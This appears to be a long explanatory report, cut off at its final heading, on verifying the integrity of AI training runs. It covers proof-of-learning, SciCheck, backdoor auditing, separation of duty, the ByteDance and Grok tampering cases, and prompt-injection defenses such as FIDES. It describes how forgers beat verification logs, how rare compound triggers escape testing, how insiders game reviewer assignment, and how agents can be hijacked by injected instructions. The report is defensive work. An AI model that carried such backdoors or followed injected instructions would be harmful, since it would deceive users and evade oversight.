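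Weights could be defined as valid if the file has the right structure and contains only finite numbers. This check catches corrupted files but not backdoored models. Validity could also mean that the model passes a set of behavioural tests, but this fits C2 badly because the rule assumes that the data are valid before each step. A model with random starting weights fails every test of ability, so training would begin in an invalid state, with no validity for the rule to preserve.

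The definition that fits C2 best is procedural: weights are valid if they came from a declared starting point through declared updates on declared data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, state this exactly. Let θᵢ be the weights before update i, sᵢ the optimizer's state, dᵢ the batch of data and f the declared update. The update is invalid if

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) ≠ f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ).

A run is valid if it contains no invalid updates. Clark and Wilson's reasoning then implies that if the starting point is valid and every step preserves validity, the final checkpoint is valid too.

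*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version, which checks whether the record looks like one that an honest run of the declared procedure would produce. A verifier cannot simply train again and compare the results, because two honest runs from different random starting weights end with different but equally good models.

Neither version covers whether the model is good. Biba's definition of integrity has the same limit, because it requires only that a system follow a code of behaviour. In a training run, that code is the declared procedure, which can include training on poisoned data.

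### Three ways to check a checkpoint

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file. If the developer keeps a register of finished checkpoints and their hashes, a file whose hash matches an entry is almost certainly the registered checkpoint. This check takes little compute and detects a model swap, but it can't detect whether the registered model was already bad.

Re-execution tests procedural validity directly by repeating the recorded training steps and comparing the resulting weights with the saved ones. Behavioural tests check the model's answers to prompts, and interpretability tests check its internal calculations for suspicious patterns. Both examine the model itself, regardless of its history, but cover only a sample of what it might do.

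The table assumes that the verifier repeats every step and that any backdoor has a rare trigger.

| What went wrong | Hash | Full re-execution | Random test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the registered checkpoint with a backdoored one | Finds it | Finds it | Probably miss it |
| Someone trained on undeclared poisoned data partway through | Misses it | Finds it | Probably miss it |
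| The declared web data contained a backdoor | Misses it | Misses it | Probably miss it |
| The declared grading code rewarded flattery | Misses it | Misses it | Probably find it |

Repeating a frontier training run in full would cost about as much as the original, so researchers have looked for ways to check only part of it.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the basic method. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove that it had trained the model, and a company to be able to check training work that it had sent to outside machines. The method has five steps:

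1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. For every step, it also records which examples it used, a fingerprint of those examples and settings such as the step size.
2. The trainer encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If they are supposed to be random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
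4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between saved checkpoints and selects the Q largest moves from each pass through the data.
5. For each selected move, the verifier loads the weights Wₜ, repeats the k recorded steps and obtains W′₍ₜ₊ₖ₎. It accepts the move if the distance between W′₍ₜ₊ₖ₎ and the logged W₍ₜ₊ₖ₎ is at most a tolerance δ.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest updates because updates in honest training tend to be small, while someone who pieced together a false training history would probably need a large one somewhere.

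The tolerance is necessary because an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs and chip types. These small differences build up over k steps. A verifier using a tight tolerance will therefore reject honest trainers, but loosening it leaves more room for forgery.

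### How forgers beat the logs

An early attack exploited the verifier's tolerance, δ. The forger has a finished model but not its training history, so he invents a series of intermediate checkpoints, each less than δ from the next. He then alters the training examples until they produce almost no update. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights barely move, so they stay within δ of the next invented checkpoint.

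Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only if the forger could choose the checking interval. On one set of small images, it had succeeded with k = 100 and δ = 0.1 but failed when they reduced these to k = 10 and δ = 0.01. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. All seven inventors of proof-of-learning helped write the paper.

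The attacks exploited two design choices. The verifier used a single fixed tolerance, which is too loose at some points in a run. It also always checked the largest weight updates, so a forger could control what was checked by computing the large updates honestly and hiding false ones among the small.

As a partial repair, Fang and colleagues suggested a tolerance that depends on the size of the update. If g is the logged update and g′ the verifier's rerun, the verifier accepts only if

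‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

A forged training segment now fails the check if rerunning it barely changes the weights, because the allowed discrepancy shrinks with the size of that change. This stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future attacks, because nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines reruns of a few segments with tests that need less computation and are applied to every segment. In the main test, as *Verde* (2025) explains, the verifier checks whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the test's designers tried attacks only one at a time. Liu and Sharma add that the test is poor at finding undeclared data, because a model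 can memorize the declared examples and still have been trained on others.

Cryptographic proofs would avoid these statistical arguments, but *Verde* estimates that computing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. On the same hardware, a proof for a two-month training run would take over 1,600 years. *Verde* instead uses refereed delegation, in which several providers do the same job and a referee settles any disagreement. For a frontier run, this would mean paying for the training at least twice.

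Another problem is that most of this work considers a forger, while an AI developer worries about a saboteur. The forger wants credit for training he did not do, so a defence succeeds if cheating takes as much computation as honest training. That may not stop a saboteur inside the company, who can use its chips and may need to alter only a few training steps.

### SciCheck

SciCheck revises proof-of-learning for scientists who want to check one another's models. The trainer experiments freely, then posts a "blueprint" to a tamper-evident ledger. The blueprint fixes the dataset, the model's design, the settings and the procedure for one run. During the run, the trainer posts one hash for each pass to commit to all of that pass's checkpoints.

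A verifier then applies two tests. For the first, she trains a reference model of her own on part of the data and uses it to build a statistical judge, which compares the submitted run's step-by-step statistics with hers. For the second, she draws ten segments of 50 steps at random and repeats them. She measures the error in each as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where w is the segment's starting weights, w′ its logged end and ŵ the end that she reaches. Dividing by the distance moved means that a segment whose logged weights never changed has an error of 1. She sets the tolerance from reruns of her own training.

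Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment had 1,620 training runs on three kinds of small network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some of the dishonest trainers reversed the signs of some gradient values, the numbers that determine which way the optimizer changes each weight. Others corrupted training labels, or trained for only part of the run and invented the rest. SciCheck's F1 score, which balances missed cheats against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.906 and 0.976 depending on the network. It rejected no honest runs on two of the networks and 4.4% of honest runs on the third.

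The reruns accounted for most of the detection. The statistical judge could detect strong sign-flipping because flipping the sign of each gradient value with probability s multiplies the values' average by 1 − 2s while leaving their sizes unchanged. The judge's main measure uses the square of that average, so it scales by (1 − 2s)². Flipping 10% of the values leaves 64% of the measure, and flipping 30% leaves 16%. But none of the statistical detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried flagged an invented stretch of training that copied genuine statistics.

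If a share s of a run's segments is invented and the verifier checks k segments at random, the run passes with probability at most about (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 0.1 and k = 10, that is 35%. In the experiments, SciCheck accepted 31–47% of such runs. To catch 95% of them, the verifier must check 29 segments.

SciCheck is much less likely to catch a saboteur who tampers with a single segment to plant a backdoor. It catches him only if the verifier draws that segment, which had a 1.5–12% chance of happening in these runs. In a hypothetical run of a million steps, ten 50-step segments would cover only 0.05%. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test forgers who design their logs to survive reruns. Their protocol did not yet require each segment to start where the previous one ended, or the last to end at the submitted model, so a trainer could have logged one run and submitted the model from another.

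Verification cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining, mostly because of the reference model. A frontier developer would not pay that to verify a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could drop the judge and keep the reruns, which took under 1.5 seconds per submission at this small scale.

### A fingerprint at every update

Liu and Sharma's system closes the gap between segments. At every update, it multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors to get a much smaller set of numbers as a fingerprint, which it hashes and adds to a signed chain. It also records the optimizer's state and the batch of data. A trainer who swaps the weights between updates breaks the chain, unless the change leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change cannot be confined to a few weights. When they optimized a model to evade the fingerprint, the system still detected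 every altered model they plotted.

The system also replays about 1% of the updates during training, on the trainer's own chips, so it doesn't have to compare results from different hardware. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. This is far less overhead than SciCheck adds, but they used only two GPUs, and a frontier run uses thousands.

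They report almost certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts that earlier work found sufficient for poisoning. But their simulated attacks spread the data evenly through training. If replay catches each altered update with probability 1%, it catches at least one of m altered updates with probability 1 − 0.99ᵐ. For 250 poisoned documents in 250 separate updates, that is 92%. If an attacker packs the same documents into ten updates, the probability drops to under 10%. Packing makes each poisoned document less effective, but the attacker could add more documents to compensate. A developer could counter this by replaying more updates.

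The program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own machine, with its code deliberately obscured. Liu and Sharma's weakest assumption is that the trainer cannot forge this program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. That may be good enough for a public leaderboard, but it is a strong assumption when the trainer is a hostile insider with administrator access.

Even a perfect version would certify only the declared procedure. If the poison is in the declared crawl, every update replays correctly.

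### Searching for planted behaviour

Examining the finished model does not depend on anyone's account of its training. The trouble is the number of possible prompts. Suppose a trigger appears in a random test prompt with probability one in a billion. The chance that a million independent tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the testers would need about three billion prompts. An attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger. A particular string of ten lower-case letters is one of about 141 trillion.

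Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. If each appears independently in one test prompt in a million, both appear in one in a trillion. They also imagine a coding model that plants bugs at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. Testers could supply the trigger, see a bug and take it for an ordinary mistake.

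Random prompts are the weakest form of testing, and auditors with more access can do better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is encouraging for a developer's own auditors, who can have the same access as the successful teams. But the study tested only one model. Its hidden aim also affected ordinary answers, so the teams did not have to guess a secret trigger, which makes the result better evidence about finding secret loyalties than about finding backdoors.

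Outside auditors usually have less information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. Checks under Clark and Wilson's rule C1 likewise establish validity only at the moment they run.

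An auditor also has to know that the model she tested is the one the company registered. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a cryptographic protocol for this. The developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test, and so cannot swap in a better-behaved model after seeing the questions. The developer can then prove the result without handing over the weights. This combines the hash check with the behavioural check, but the auditor still has to choose the right questions.

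### The case for certifying the process anyway

A sceptic could say that certifying the pipeline misses what users care about, which is whether the model is safe. A training run can have a signed history and still be poisoned. The certificate might even do harm if customers took it as a promise about the model's behaviour.

Certifying the process narrows down where a fault can have entered. Suppose users discover that a released model writes insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase. Without reliable records, the cause could be a swapped file, an altered checkpoint, a changed setting or any document in the crawl, and the developer would have to suspect everyone who had access to any of them. If the hash matches, nobody swapped the file after registration. If the chain of updates is unbroken and the replays agree, undeclared training is unlikely, and the developer can calculate its probability.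 That leaves the declared code, settings, data and starting model. Investigators have exact copies of these and can search the data for the phrase.

Certification also forces an insider who can no longer edit a checkpoint unnoticed to poison the declared data or code instead. Filters and reviewers may find the poison there, and a copy remains for investigators.

These benefits are smallest for web data, because the crawl is the largest declared input and the one that strangers can write to. Searching the data also works only if the text contains a recognizable trace, which subliminal learning would not leave. The process check does not detect the insecure code, so someone has to notice it before anyone looks for its source.

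## Separation of duty among the staff who change a model

Controls that leave an insider no way to poison a model except through the declared data, code or settings help only if a colleague must review the change before it enters a production run and the insider can't choose a colleague who will let it through.

Under Clark and Wilson's basic separation rule, a person who certifies a procedure may not execute it, at least on production data. Suppose an engineer may both certify and run the program that enters finished checkpoints in the developer's register. She could certify a version that accepts any file, then use it to register a model she had trained elsewhere. If she may not run the program, she needs someone else to submit her file.

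The permission lists, which set out who may run which procedure on which data, need the same protection. Rule C3 requires someone to certify that the lists divide duties properly, and rule E4 lets only the certifier change them. If the people who run the procedures could edit the lists, an operator could give himself a second duty or replace the certified program with his own, and the system would enforce the altered list. The certifier could also abuse her control of the lists, but because she may not run the procedures herself, she would have to list an accomplice or a false account.

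### Five duties in a production run

A developer could divide a production run as follows.

| Duty | What the person does | Who might do it | Must not also |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Submits the exact code, data and settings, with reasons | Researcher or data engineer | Review; approve release |
| Review | Checks that these files do what the proposer claims | Specialist in the same field | Propose; approve release |
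| Launch | Starts the run from the reviewed files | Cluster operator | Register |
| Register | Checks the finished checkpoint's hash against the training job's log and enters it in the register | Security or records staff | Launch; approve release |
| Approve release | Judges the evaluation results and names the registered checkpoint to deploy | Manager outside the training team | Propose; review; register |

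Five of the ten possible pairs must never coincide:

- A proposer who reviewed would be approving his own change.
- A proposer who approved release would be judging his own results.
- A reviewer who approved release would be the only person a dishonest proposer had to win over.
- A launcher who registered could start a run with altered settings and record it as the approved one.
- A registrar who approved release could register a model trained elsewhere and send it to users.

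One person can hold both duties in any of the other pairs if the software checks hashes. For example, a researcher may launch his own run if the launch program accepts only the files the reviewer saw. Three people can therefore cover all five duties: one proposes and launches, another reviews and registers, and a third approves release. A fourth person certifies the procedures and keeps the permission lists. This minimum staffing makes collusion easier, because the proposer needs only one accomplice, the person who reviews and registers, to get a bad model as far as the release decision.

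The same division applies to changes during a run. If a run crashes at night, the engineer on call can restart it on her own from the last checkpoint, using the same files. If she also wants to reduce the step size, someone else has to review the change.

Permission lists alone cannot stop engineers from approving their own changes, because engineers usually review one another's work and so need permission both to propose and to review. The system also has to check, for each change, that the reviewer is not the proposer. Security engineers call this dynamic separation of duty. Under static separation, nobody holds both permissions. Dynamic separation has two common loopholes. A proposer can edit a file after the reviewer has approved it, unless the approval applies to one exact hash. A reviewer can also rewrite part of a change, which makes her a proposer of that part, so it needs another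 reviewer.

The reviewer matters more than the release approver for catching a backdoor, because ordinary evaluations will probably never include the trigger. But a change that poisons the model can look trivial. The data engineer who raised an obscure source's share changed only one number in the mixture file. To review that change properly, the reviewer has to read some of the source's documents and ask why the model should train on them twenty times.

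### How often a corrupt pair succeeds

Separation of duty fails when the people it separates collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs an operation, so that colluders would be safe only if they happened to be chosen together. How much this helps depends on what happens after a change is rejected.

Suppose a developer has 20 qualified reviewers, one of whom is corrupt, and that honest reviewers always reject a bad change. A proposer who picks his own reviewer always succeeds. If the system picks at random, he succeeds 1 time in 20. But if nobody reports rejections, he can submit the change again, and each new reviewer sees it as if for the first time. With c corrupt reviewers among n, his chance of success within a attempts is

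1 − (1 − c/n)ᵃ.

For one corrupt reviewer in 20 and ten attempts, that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| How the developer assigns reviewers | One attempt | Ten attempts, no record of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer chooses; 1 of 20 corrupt | 100% | 100% |
| One at random; 1 of 20 corrupt | 5% | 40% |
| One at random; 2 of 20 corrupt | 10% | 65% |
| Two at random, who must both agree; 2 of 20 corrupt | 0.5% | 5% |
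| One at random; only 3 understand the change, 1 of them corrupt | 33% | 98% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for specialized work such as data mixing, because even a large engineering department may have only three people who can judge the edit.

The developer therefore has to record rejections. If the first rejection stops the change until someone investigates, the proposer's chance of getting it approved stays at 5%. If the developer investigates only after the third rejection, the proposer gets three attempts and the chance rises to 14%. Honest engineers also have changes rejected often, so a simple count would not identify the attacker. The record should include the exact files, the reviewer's name and her reasons. Investigators can then look for a change that one reviewer rejected as harmful and that was resubmitted, barely altered, to another. The system can also send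 resubmissions to the reviewer who rejected the original change.

An attacker can avoid any rejection if he learns who his reviewer is before she starts reading. He withdraws the change and resubmits it until the system draws his accomplice, which takes 20 submissions on average, and no honest reviewer reads it. The log must therefore also include withdrawals and requests for a different reviewer.

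A fixed rota of approvers is worse than random choice, because the proposer of a change can wait for an accomplice's turn. The SL5 draft reproduces US government guidance that organizations should consider rotating approval duties to reduce collusion. Thiergart and colleagues do not add that the rotation should be unpredictable, but it has to be to lower the chance that an accomplice approves the change.

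Honest mistakes can matter more than corruption. If an honest reviewer misses a bad change with probability m, one attempt against the pool of 20 succeeds with probability

1/20 + (19/20)m.

With m = 10%, a single attempt succeeds 14.5% of the time, and at least one of ten unrecorded attempts succeeds 79% of the time. Once m exceeds 1/19, or about 5%, the attacker gains more from careless reviewers than from his accomplice. A developer can estimate m by deliberately submitting harmful changes and counting how many get through, as long as someone removes them before launch. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar test for data filters, using samples the filter should catch.

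### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. The company said in a statement, which Futurism quotes in English, that he had interfered with a research project of the commercial technology team but had not affected formal commercial projects or ByteDance's large models. Social media posts had claimed that he disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 H100 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

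The company then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. These are one side's claims, but they describe a familiar kind of culprit, an insider with a grievance and legitimate access.

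If the allegation is true, one person wrote a harmful change and added it to a shared project alone. A rule that someone else must review each change would forbid this, though whether ByteDance had such a rule for research code is a separate question. Clark and Wilson insisted on separation of duty for production data, and ByteDance says this was not production.

Two-person approval would probably have stopped him if he made his changes in a code repository that required review and the reviewer understood them. It would not have stopped him if he could edit files or running jobs directly on the cluster. It is unclear from press accounts of ByteDance's statement which he did. The alleged tampering spanned two months, so even a log that a second person read each week might have limited the damage.

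### The change to Grok's instructions

The other case concerns a model already in use, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message. According to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

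This was a change to deployment configuration. Nobody retrained the model, and xAI could undo the change by restoring the old text.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and it said that someone had circumvented it. The failure was therefore one of enforcement. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the prompt was constrained data, and the system should have refused any change that did not come through the certified procedure. A second approver would have stopped this change only if Grok's servers had rejected prompts without a recorded approval. A stricter written policy would have made no difference.

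xAI promised additional checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", as quoted in Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*. It also began publishing Grok's prompts and announced a round-the-clock monitoring team. The checks could prevent another unauthorized change, while publishing the prompts and monitoring help people notice one. Publishing works only if the published prompt is the one the servers use.

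Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar incident three months earlier. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Either xAI did not close the gap after February, or someone found another.

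Users noticed the May change quickly because Grok raised the subject in public replies. A data engineer who bypassed review in the same way might leave no visible sign for months, and the developer could not undo her change by restoring a text file.

### Administrators and executives

The duty table leaves out the people who run the systems that enforce it. A storage administrator can usually overwrite any file, and an administrator of the review software may be able to mark a change as approved, so either could do alone what the table divides among five people.

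Thiergart and colleagues suggest "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms", in which no one person holds a complete key. In the simplest version, the key K is a string of bits. The developer generates a random string A of the same length, gives A to one custodian and gives B = K ⊕ A to the other. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere. Neither string alone reveals anything about K, but A ⊕ B equals K. If the cluster runs only jobs signed with K, neither custodian can launch one alone.

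Administrators could still capture the complete key on the machine where the custodians combine it, or switch off the cluster's signature check. The developer has to combine the key and check signatures on hardware that those administrators do not control.

Executives can bypass the rules without touching a computer. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a chief executive could pressure reviewers, and they cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as cases of concentrated power without accountability. Two-person approval assumes that the two people decide independently. If an executive can promote or dismiss every reviewer, and all of them would give in, then c = n in the formula above and the executive succeeds on the first attempt.

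One remedy is to give executives no write access. A chief executive needs the authority to decide on a release, but not permission to edit a dataset or a checkpoint. To tamper with the model, he would have to recruit an engineer who has access, and that engineer could refuse or report him. The engineer could also tamper with the model on her own. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior staff have hands-on access to data and weights, and that their actions attract less attention within the organization than an executive's.

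A reviewer under pressure also needs a safe way to report it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines three possible compliance regimes for AI developers. Only the one that the government would enforce by law includes whistleblower protections. The other two, based on federal purchasing and industry certification, rely on outside audits and incident reports, and an executive who controls what the company reports could circumvent the incident reporting.

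The threat of prosecution may not deter an insider who uses only the permissions he already has. Banerjee and Aarne believe that US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. They know of no case that tests whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, covers employees who subvert a model through legitimate access.

Some override is still necessary. Guidance in the SL5 draft tells organizations to weigh the risks of dual approval where public safety requires an immediate response. A developer can handle most emergencies by letting one person stop a run or return the service to the previous approved release, while requiring two people to start or change anything. Someone could abuse this power, and an idle cluster is expensive, but stopping a run does not add hidden behaviour to a model. Each use of the override should go to a reviewer who does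 not report to the person who used it.

### What standards and developers require

Requiring two approvals to read weights protects against theft, but it doesn't stop a data engineer from changing the model by editing the file that sets the training data mixture. Approving a change to training data also requires more of the second person, who has to understand the data, whereas a security officer can review a request to copy weights by checking who is asking, why, and where the copy will go.

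The SL5 draft's separation-of-duty requirements are strongest for model weights. Under its dual-authorization control, companies choose which actions need two people, with emphasis on operations involving their most capable models and the keys that protect them. Operations on the weights require at least one custodian from the most thoroughly vetted of five staff levels. Two authorized people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure rooms. A company could choose to require two people for dataset changes, but the control does not require it to.

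For code, Thiergart and colleagues rely on testing and signatures. Only signed programs may run on the isolated systems that hold the weights, and nobody may write code interactively there, so an engineer could not patch a production run while it was running. Elsewhere on the network, experiments may use code that has not had a full human review if they run in confined environments.

Outside data is screened automatically, and a person reviews what the screening flags. If it flags too much, the company may review only a sample. A second person therefore checks suspicious material but does not approve every change, and poisoned data that the screening misses may never reach a human reviewer. The standard is voluntary and aims to let companies reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

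RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* is less strict. Its design-phase controls allow only authorized roles to start or modify training and require backups of logs that nobody can alter, but they do not require a second approver. An authorized engineer could therefore start an altered run alone, and the log would show that she had permission. The controls also include multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, but this only checks one person's identity in two ways.

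Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations are the closest to the duty table. They recommend approval by more than one person for deploying a model, modifying a dataset or updating a data filter, and independent verification that the deployed model matches an authorized checkpoint. They also suggest giving each stage of filtering to a separate team, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They admit that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate power in the few people who do understand it. These are recommendations in a policy paper, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that friction keeps companies from adopting such measures.

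Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft. But Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so their names are not evidence that any of the three companies divides duties this way. After the Grok incident, xAI committed to reviewing every change to system prompts before it is made, but this commitment does not cover training data or weights. Mitch and colleagues describe companies' approaches to security as inconsistent and question whether self-regulation is adequate under competitive pressure.

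A more general standard may come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI in a series of supplements. These will cover training and test data, model weights and configuration settings. The dual-authorization control in the SL5 draft comes from that catalogue, so NIST could apply it to mixture files as well as checkpoints.

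## AI agents that write and review training code

AI agents now write much of the code that engineers submit for review. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These figures are self-reported and do not measure how closely anyone read the merged code. Banerjee and Aarne give an older figure of 25–30% of new code at major technology companies, though companies may count AI-written code differently.

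Both integrity models assume that a subject acts for an identifiable person. In the MITRE design for Multics, every process belongs to a user and takes its protection properties from that user. According to *Foundations of scientific research* (2012), rule E2 of the Clark-Wilson model ties each user to particular procedures and data, and rule E3 requires the system to authenticate anyone who tries to run a procedure.

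An engineer who logs in and starts a coding agent satisfies these rules, but she may choose very little of what the agent does next. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines levels of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises the session. At level 4, it plans, writes, tests and submits a change, and a person judges only the finished result. The engineer's name on a level 4 change shows that she requested it, but doesn't establish who decided its contents.

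### User, procedure or raw input

An agent could count as a user, a transformation procedure or a source of unconstrained data in Clark and Wilson's model. The choice determines which part of the system must be shown to be trustworthy.

| If the agent is a | Authentication | Certification | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent needs its own account and key | Someone certifies which duties it may hold | The log names the agent and the engineer who started it |
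| Transformation procedure | The system authenticates the engineer who runs it | Someone must show that it leaves valid data valid | The log identifies the exact weights, instructions and tools |
| Source of unconstrained data | The system authenticates whoever submits the output | Someone certifies the procedure that accepts or rejects the output | The log holds the output, the decision and the reasons |

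Giving agents their own accounts lets the log separate their actions from those of the engineers. But authenticating an agent proves less than authenticating a person. A key shows which program sent a request, and an agent that has just read an attacker's instructions on a web page still holds the same key. An engineer could also start two agents and have one approve the other's change, so separation of duty checks have to treat an engineer and all her agents as one person. A company cannot dismiss or sue an agent, so a person has to answer for what it does.

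If the agent is treated as a transformation procedure, rule C2 requires someone to certify that it will always leave valid code valid. Nobody can show this, because the agent's edits depend on weights that nobody can fully interpret and on whatever text it comes across. Any certification would lapse whenever the developer updated the model, rewrote the agent's instructions or gave it a new tool. An undetected fault in the agent could also pass into the training code that produces its replacement.

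The remaining option requires no proof about the agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes such a design for coding agents. Because the model reads trusted and untrusted text together, the surrounding software treats its tool calls (requests to run a command or change a file) as untrusted and checks each one against permissions stored outside the conversation. In a training pipeline, an agent's script would likewise be unconstrained data until a certified merge procedure accepted it. Rule C5 requires that procedure to handle any possible script, including one that an attacker effectively dictated. Some conditions, such as which files the script changes, are easy to check exactly. But no program can decide in general whether code will corrupt a model, so the procedure must also include a reviewer's judgment.

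This last option suits training code best, and the agent can still have its own account for logging. Clark and Wilson's rule C4 requires each procedure to record enough information to reconstruct what it did. For an agent's change, the record would need to include the engineer's request, the model version, everything the agent read and the files it produced. Without knowing what the agent read, investigators could not tell a hijacked agent from a faulty one.

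### An agent opens a web page

Under Biba's low-water-mark rule, a subject falls to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. As before, reviewed code is at level 2, experimental branches are at level 1 and web text is at level 0. An engineer asks an agent to speed up the part of a training script that loads data:

1. The agent starts at level 2 and opens the script, which is also at level 2. Its level does not change.
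2. A library call fails, so it opens a web page to find the new syntax. Its level becomes min(2, 0) = 0.
3. It writes a fix and tries to save the script. The write requires 2 ≤ 0, so the system refuses.
4. It tries an experimental branch instead. That requires 1 ≤ 0, so the system refuses again. The agent can save the fix only in a level-0 scratch file.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) interprets Biba the same way: once an agent has read untrusted data, it may not authorize a high-integrity action. The rule applies even if the data was harmless. Restarting the agent restores it to level 2 but erases what it learned. Any notes it saved about that data are at level 0, and a new session that reads them also drops to level 0.

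Stricter labels would stop the agent even sooner. *Authority Is Not a String* treats the contents of the working repository and the output of commands as untrusted, since any contributor might have written them. By that standard, the agent falls to level 0 when it opens the script. A developer can avoid this by giving staff-reviewed files a separate label. The agent's own weights pose a harder problem, because they were trained on web text and so have a corruption level of 0. If an agent had to start at the level of its weights, no agent trained on web text could ever edit reviewed code. Designers of practical systems therefore assume that the model itself is trustworthy.

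### FIDES

These systems defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read and the agent follows them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present one called FIDES. It labels every piece of data T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and anything derived from both is U. Before a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, the system combines the label of the decision to act, ℓ, with the labels of the n details supplied with it. The action goes ahead only if

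ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T,

where ⊔ gives U if any of the labels is U.

FIDES applies the low-water-mark rule with two levels, and it also gives the agent a way to handle untrusted text without reading it. The system stores the text in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have an isolated model with no tools answer a question about its contents. If the answer can only be yes or no, the attacker controls at most one bit, and the policy may let the agent act on the answer. The planning model can also read the text in full, but its later actions then count as untrusted.

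In the training-script example, the agent could learn whether a library still supports a certain option, but it could not read sample code from the page and then edit the script. The policy should also forbid the agent from pasting the page's code into the script unread. FIDES can allow this for the body of a message, but in a training script the pasted code itself would do the damage.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks planted in the data. Using the model GPT-4o, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks. With the label checks on, none succeeded, once the researchers had set aside cases that the benchmark misjudged. The cost appeared in the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

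| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES, and to 42% when the checks were added to an ordinary agent. Some of the loss occurred because the model handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many of the banking failures were the policy working as intended, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. "Fix the bug described in this report" is the same kind of task if outsiders can file reports.

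### CaMeL and the 2026 successors

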